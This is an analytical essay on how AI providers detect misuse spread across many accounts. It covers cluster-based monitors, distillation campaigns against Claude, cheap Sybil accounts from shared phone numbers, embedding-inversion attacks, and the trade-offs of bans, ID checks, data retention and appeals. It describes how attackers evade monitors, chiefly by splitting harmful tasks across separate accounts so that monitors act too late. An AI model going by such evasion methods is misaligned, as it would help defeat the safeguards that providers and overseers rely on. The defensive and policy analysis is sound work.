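Real attackers may be less careful than the ones in the proof. The six people who attacked the online monitor used 1,159 user IDs, but the monitor still caught many of their attempts because they kept reusing variants of the same text. The distillation campaigns against Claude left even more evidence, including unusual prompts and correlated IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

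The distillation case is good evidence that cluster triggers can be useful. Its prompts broke the assumption that attack requests look like innocent ones, so grouping them by content could reveal that something was wrong. But Sun and colleagues already allow their ideal defender to use every link it can find, so their limits apply only to accounts that the provider still cannot connect after trying everything. The case also supports them on one point, because establishing who was responsible required evidence from outside the prompts.

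We also can't estimate from known cases how many attackers leave no links, because providers are more likely to catch careless ones. A distillation campaign is hard to hide because it needs millions of answers, while the split tasks in the dataset need four on average.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks are synthetic programming problems in one field, and that they constructed the traffic and decided how to group the accounts. Public data doesn't show who pools answers or which accounts belong to the same person, so nobody outside the providers can check how realistic the groupings are.

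The selection of tasks may also have made defence seem to require refusing a larger share of innocent requests than it would in practice. That share depends on how unevenly the lookalikes are spread across the steps, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves it unchanged. If the steps in the earlier example had 1, 25 and 40 lookalikes, stopping the attack would mean refusing 1 innocent request in 66, or 1.5%. With 10, 25 and 40, the figure is 13%. Sun and colleagues required at least ten lookalikes for every operation, which excluded tasks with one very rare step. Real requests are probably spread less evenly than a set that models wrote to order, and some harmful tasks include a step that hardly anyone else needs, such as Livelsberger's question about buying a gun anonymously.

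### Evidence from outside the text

A provider that wants to know who is behind a group needs information that would differ between the two worlds. Several sources could supply it:

- **Verified identity.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, proposes at most one root credential per person. It would also tie every agent to its owner, so that others can see when several agents belong to one person. The framework compares this with existing checks that rely on official documents, or on phone and credit card numbers that one person can't easily obtain in bulk. Such checks also burden honest customers.
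- **Account history.** Payment records, reputation and a long record of similar work help a provider recognise regular customers. This moves it from the expensive extreme, where every request arrives through a new group, towards the cheap one.
- **Evidence of use.** If an AI agent runs its code in an environment that the provider controls, the provider may be able to see someone assembling the pieces. A confirmed report from a victim can also show what the answers were for.

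Identity checks that work perfectly stop one person from posing as three, which is the easiest way to obscure who is behind a group. But three verified people can still pool their answers, and a verified reseller can still pass on requests from strangers.

Providers can also make new accounts cost something. Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack, and a common defence is to require a resource, such as a phone number, for each identity. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that this fails to impose the intended cost if one resource can support several identities. Suppose a phone number costs $K$ and can verify up to $m$ accounts, and each account has other costs of $c$. The cost of $g$ accounts is then

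$$K\left\lceil\frac{g}{m}\right\rceil+gc \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad g(K+c)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With invented prices of \$1 for a phone number and \$0.10 per account for everything else, a provider might expect 100 accounts to cost \$110. If each number can verify five accounts, the 100 accounts cost \$30. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstated the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest reported market price for an account was lower than the cost of verifying it with its own number, which suggests that sellers use one number for several accounts.

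Raising the price of a phone number would burden honest people most, because someone who opens one account can't spread the cost over several. Limiting how many accounts can share a number avoids this. Maleki and colleagues show that a low enough limit removes the discount from sharing a number without changing what a person with one account pays.

Even an accurate account price would do little against a task split among a few accounts. At \$1.10 each, four accounts cost \$4.40. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found in the first distillation campaigns would have cost about \$26,400, which an AI company could easily afford. An account price probably works best against people who need many accounts and have little money, such as small-scale scammers. Against a well-funded attacker, or one who needs only a few answers, a provider would benefit more from knowing its regular customers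 well enough to notice when an unfamiliar account asks for something that few people need.

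## Which action to take and whom it affects

A provider that can't be sure who is behind a suspicious group of prompts still has to decide what to do about it. Its options range from logging it to telling the authorities. The more an action could hurt an innocent person, and the harder it is to undo, the surer the provider should be before taking it.

| Action | How sure the provider should be | How easily it can undo a mistake |
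|---|---|---|
| Log the cluster | Any alarm is enough | Easily, if it deletes the record |
| Watch the accounts more closely | A weak alarm is enough | Mostly, though staff may have read private text |
| Send the request to a second judge | A weak alarm is enough | Only a short delay to make up for |
| Refuse the current request | The request probably serves a harmful aim, or the harm would be grave | The person can ask again, but has lost time |
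| Limit a capability | The account probably seeks harmful help in that field | It can restore the capability, but not the missed work |
| Ask for identity or purpose | Something specific about the account looks wrong | It can delete the documents, but the person has already disclosed them |
| Suspend accounts | Strong evidence about each account | It can restore access, but not missed deadlines |
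| Share intelligence | Evidence that would convince an outsider | Hardly at all, because others hold copies |

Even logging can have lasting effects. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API customers' prompts and answers within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the rules, it can keep the text for two years and the classifier scores for seven. If a cluster alarm counted as such a flag, Anthropic could keep an innocent person's prompts for two years because strangers had written similar ones.

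Limiting a capability can work well when the danger lies in one field. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones, and Anthropic estimates that those models provided mainly clerical help.

Suspension often inconveniences innocent customers more than it does attackers. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days. An innocent customer is more likely to file an appeal and wait.

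Anthropic shared its findings about the platform with other AI companies and governments. It did not publicly name the scientists or institutions in its biology cases. It said it was not claiming that the scientists had intended harm, and that naming them could expose them to harm.

### Why one alarm can justify a review but not a ban

Suppose one alarm in a hundred is right, as with the rule of 11 flags in the earlier example. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is right, $H$ the harm that stopping the campaign would prevent, and $L$ the loss to innocent people if the provider bans their whole cluster. The expected benefit of an immediate ban is

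$$pH-(1-p)L$$

A review costs $c$. If the reviewer recognises a share $r$ of campaigns and mistakes a share $f$ of innocent clusters for campaigns, the expected benefit of reviewing first and banning only what the reviewer confirms is

$$prH-(1-p)fL-c$$

In a hypothetical example, 1% of alarms are real campaigns, each of which does \$50,000 of harm if it isn't stopped. The rest are innocent clusters of 20 accounts, and banning one costs its members \$200 each, or \$4,000 in total. Banning every flagged cluster immediately loses \$3,460 per alarm on average. A review costs \$20, recognises 80% of campaigns and mistakes 1% of innocent clusters for campaigns, so reviewing each cluster before banning it gains about \$340 per alarm.

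An immediate ban would be better than doing nothing if the alarm were right more than 7.4% of the time, which is $L/(H+L)$. At 1% certainty, a ban would still be better if the harm exceeded \$396,000, and the catastrophes that worry AI companies would cost far more than that. But the provider can also review the case, and an immediate ban is better than a review only if the harm exceeds about \$1.95 million. Even then, the provider could block the cluster's requests while a reviewer reads them, so innocent people would lose a few hours of access instead of their accounts.

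With these figures, more than half of the bans fall on innocent groups even after review, because only about 45% of the confirmed clusters are campaigns. The bans are still worthwhile on average, but a provider that acts on such evidence needs a good appeals process, which would also reduce $L$.

### Guilt by association

Suppose two people with equally clean records send the same request for help with a network script. One request lands in a cluster that already contains strangers' suspicious requests, and the system sends it to a judge. The other arrives on a quieter day and gets an immediate answer. The objection to this has three premises:

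1. The provider treats the first person worse only because of what strangers asked.
2. She didn't know about their requests and couldn't have avoided resembling them.
3. It is unfair to burden someone because of other people's conduct that she could neither know about nor avoid.

A single-prompt classifier was also trained on other people's prompts to recognize what looks suspicious, but it would have produced the same result for these two people.

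Defenders of cluster triggers can reply that the trigger only leads to a review of the individual, just as police may knock on every door in a street after a burglary without accusing the residents. This is a good reply when the review adds new evidence about the person, such as a long history of similar work or a confirmed employer.

A second review does not reliably separate innocent users from attackers if it only re-examines the cluster. The judge in Brown and colleagues' monitor can refuse a request because of how it fits together with other users' requests. A judge that ignored those requests would clear an attacker as readily as an innocent user. TwinGate has no second review.

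The other reply, that the burden is small and reversible, is true of a short delay, which most people would probably accept if it stopped serious attacks. It is much less true of a suspension. It also fails when small burdens keep falling on the same people, as they would on security engineers and toxicologists, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Having to explain yourself every week is a real burden, even if each explanation takes only a minute.

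The objection has less force when the link between accounts is evidence of a common plan. When Anthropic says it "disrupted" a weapons operation, it means it banned every account it could link to the actor. In one case, it linked nine accounts to freelancers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning those eight was defensible because all nine belonged to the same small team, but it would not have been if their prompts had merely resembled the ninth account's.

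The case of the reseller's relay that carried the orthopoxvirus grant application is less clear. Banning the relay cut off more than a dozen unrelated customers, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with viruses. The account broke Anthropic's rules, so the company had grounds to close it regardless of what those customers asked. But some of them may not have known the account broke the rules, and the ban cut them off without a separate review.

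### The burden of identity checks

An identity check lets an innocent user clear herself, so it may seem a fair compromise. Anthropic can require one when it detects signs of abuse such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and users get several attempts. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

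When most alarms are false, even a five-minute check per account takes a lot of time in total. If each of the 9,400 innocent groups flagged in the earlier example contained 20 accounts, checking every account would take about 15,700 hours of people's time.

ID checks also affect some users more than others, and a request for ID can amount to a ban for someone with no passport or driving licence. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. OpenAI may also ask for a copy of a government-issued ID. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions.

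*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who use government services, describes a participant who relied on AI to check that he had photographed his ID correctly. If he had to submit a photo of his ID to regain access to an AI model, he might need a different model to check the photo. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers waiting periods and other friction tied to a person's identity. It notes that these burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, while richer people can pay others to wait for them. Well-funded attackers can presumably pay others to wait too.

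Asking users about their purpose instead of their identity addresses what the provider wants to know, but anyone can invent a purpose. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In these programmes, the provider checks users before their first request, so nobody has to justify themselves because of a stranger's prompt. But the programmes exclude people who can't show an institution's backing, such as independent researchers.

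### Acting early or late

A provider that waits before acting gathers more evidence but also releases more answers. The damage from waiting depends on how the harm grows. In distillation, every answer adds a little to the copied model. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba would have gained nearly 3 million more exchanges with each day of delay. A split task, by contrast, may do no harm until the attacker has the last piece.

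Suppose an alarm is 1% likely to be right when the attacker has two of the four answers that a task needs, and each further suspicious request triples the odds. The third request raises the probability to 2.9% and the fourth to 8.3%, just above the 7.4% at which a ban was worthwhile in the cost example. The provider could refuse the fourth request in time, but only if it knew that the task had four parts rather than three.

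Spreading the work over separate accounts gives an attacker much more time before being caught. Brown and colleagues found that when attackers split the work within one conversation, they were on average still trying to gain access when an ordinary monitor caught them. Attackers who used separate accounts could carry out essentially the whole break-in before the monitor caught them.

The same problem arises within a single answer. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads the model's answer must either hold it back, which makes the user wait longer for the first word, or let the beginning through. A later refusal can't take back text the user has already read.

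Some harms continue after a ban. Anthropic found a subscriber, probably a consultant for Mali's state intelligence service, who had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so it doesn't need Claude.

Acting immediately can end an investigation before investigators have learned much. In its February account of distillation, Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and so could follow it from data collection to the launch of the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An immediate ban might have prevented Anthropic from seeing this, but it would also have stopped MiniMax from collecting many answers.

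A provider can often refuse a dangerous request immediately and investigate before deciding what to do about all the accounts behind it. The inquiry into the virologists' platform began with one request, about a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the application, and investigators then found the platform, which served dozens of researchers.

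### What stored embeddings reveal

A group trigger's record could expose private text even if it held only embeddings, because a trained model can often recover text from what a person would see as a list of a thousand numbers. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the research back to an attack that recovered the words of a text but not their order. Newer attacks can recover whole sentences.

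*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested one such attack, vec2text, on three encoders. The attack guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference between that embedding and the stored one to improve the guess. The test used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

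Many prompts are much longer than 80 characters, and exact recovery is probably rarer for those. But an attacker may need only the name of an illness, so the exact-match rate could also understate the risk. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovers sensitive details. They recommend access controls on stored embeddings.

According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the known attacks need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Some only require sending texts to the encoder and seeing the results. A private encoder would therefore be safer than a commercial one that anyone can query, such as the one Brown and colleagues used. It would offer less protection against a dishonest employee, who might have access to both the encoder and the record. A monitor whose judge reads earlier requests also has to store their text anyway.

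### What providers keep

The companies' terms changed several times during 2026. These are the main arrangements for business customers:

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, ordinary models | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The record stays in the customer's own cloud storage |
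| OpenAI's API, by default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which can include content, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | No prompts or answers after it has processed the request |

The 30-day data retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models took effect on June 9, 2026, and met strong resistance. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. After talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available.

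Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* describes OpenAI's default. OpenAI explains in its data controls that customers need approval for zero retention. They can also apply for an intermediate option that keeps their content out of the monitoring logs, except for images and files in rare cases.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its alternative to data retention, which would look for patterns across related interactions. The content would stay on the customer's own systems or under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI would receive what Axios calls "a narrowly defined safety signal".

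A separate record for each customer may be enough to catch stolen credentials. But a campaign spread over several customers would leave only a fragment in each record, so someone would have to combine signals from several records to detect it. This would work only if the signals were detailed enough to match fragments of a split task, and that much detail would also reveal more about innocent customers.

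Zero retention can also protect attackers. The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

### Clustering with a privacy guarantee

A provider could instead keep the data but limit what anyone can learn from the results. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the probability of any result. *Urania* (2025) presents the first system to summarise conversations with this guarantee. The system clusters conversations by embedding and describes them using only keywords that several of them share. Tamkin and colleagues did not give Clio a formal guarantee because its detailed written descriptions made one difficult to apply.

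Losing rare content is a modest price for a study of how people use AI, but a high one for detecting misuse. Suppose the alarm itself has to meet the guarantee. Adding one conversation can then multiply the probability of an alarm by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. For a campaign of $n$ conversations, it follows that

$$P(\text{alarm with the campaign})\le e^{n\varepsilon}\,P(\text{alarm without it})$$

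If $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the same traffic without the campaign has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, a task split across four conversations can raise that chance to at most 7.4%. No algorithm that satisfies the guarantee can exceed this limit. For a campaign of 50 conversations, the upper bound is about 70 billion times the original chance, so the guarantee imposes no practical limit.

Formal privacy therefore allows a system to catch distillation, but not to reliably catch a careful attacker who needs only a few answers. Clio's minimum cluster size has a similar effect. Annamalai and colleagues give a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

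### Notice and appeal

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in six months and overturned about 3% of appealed bans.

The higher rate could mean that more bans were mistaken or that reviewers had become more generous. It also doesn't measure the overall share of wrong bans, because many of the 11.4 million accounts probably belonged to fraudulent networks that never appealed, and some innocent people don't appeal. The figures don't separate accounts that Anthropic banned for their own conduct from those it banned for links to other accounts.

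On its page about warnings and appeals, Anthropic lists repeated rule violations, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms as reasons for a ban, but not links to other accounts. Users have to log in to the banned account to appeal, and can usually export their data first.

The same page describes a restriction that results from other people's conduct. If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing sees a notice at login and can click "Request a review". That member knows which group the activity came from and can probably ask a colleague what happened, whereas a member of a cluster doesn't know who the other members are.

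OpenAI warns some users before restricting them, which it describes as a chance to review and adjust their usage. The warning email includes an appeal link. This helps someone who broke a rule, but a user whose prompts only resembled strangers' prompts has nothing to adjust and can't answer the suspicion without knowing the evidence for it.

The provider can't show her the other prompts, because they are private and may be innocent too. A detailed explanation would also help attackers learn what the monitor detects. The provider could still tell her that the decision was based partly on other accounts, and ask what she was working on. A reviewer could then judge her own requests and explanation before reading the rest of the cluster, so that the other prompts don't bias the reviewer's first impression.

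The EU's Digital Services Act requires some openness about these procedures. Anthropic publishes reports under it on moderation, enforcement and complaint handling, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. The reports don't cover the API, a separate product that many businesses and most automated campaigns would presumably use.

Having people review every ban would be expensive. At five minutes each, reviewing 11.4 million bans in six months would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Reviewing all 398,000 appeals at the same rate would take about 23 people. A provider can therefore afford to have a person read every appeal even when software makes most of the bans, but this helps only the people who learn that they can appeal and then do it.
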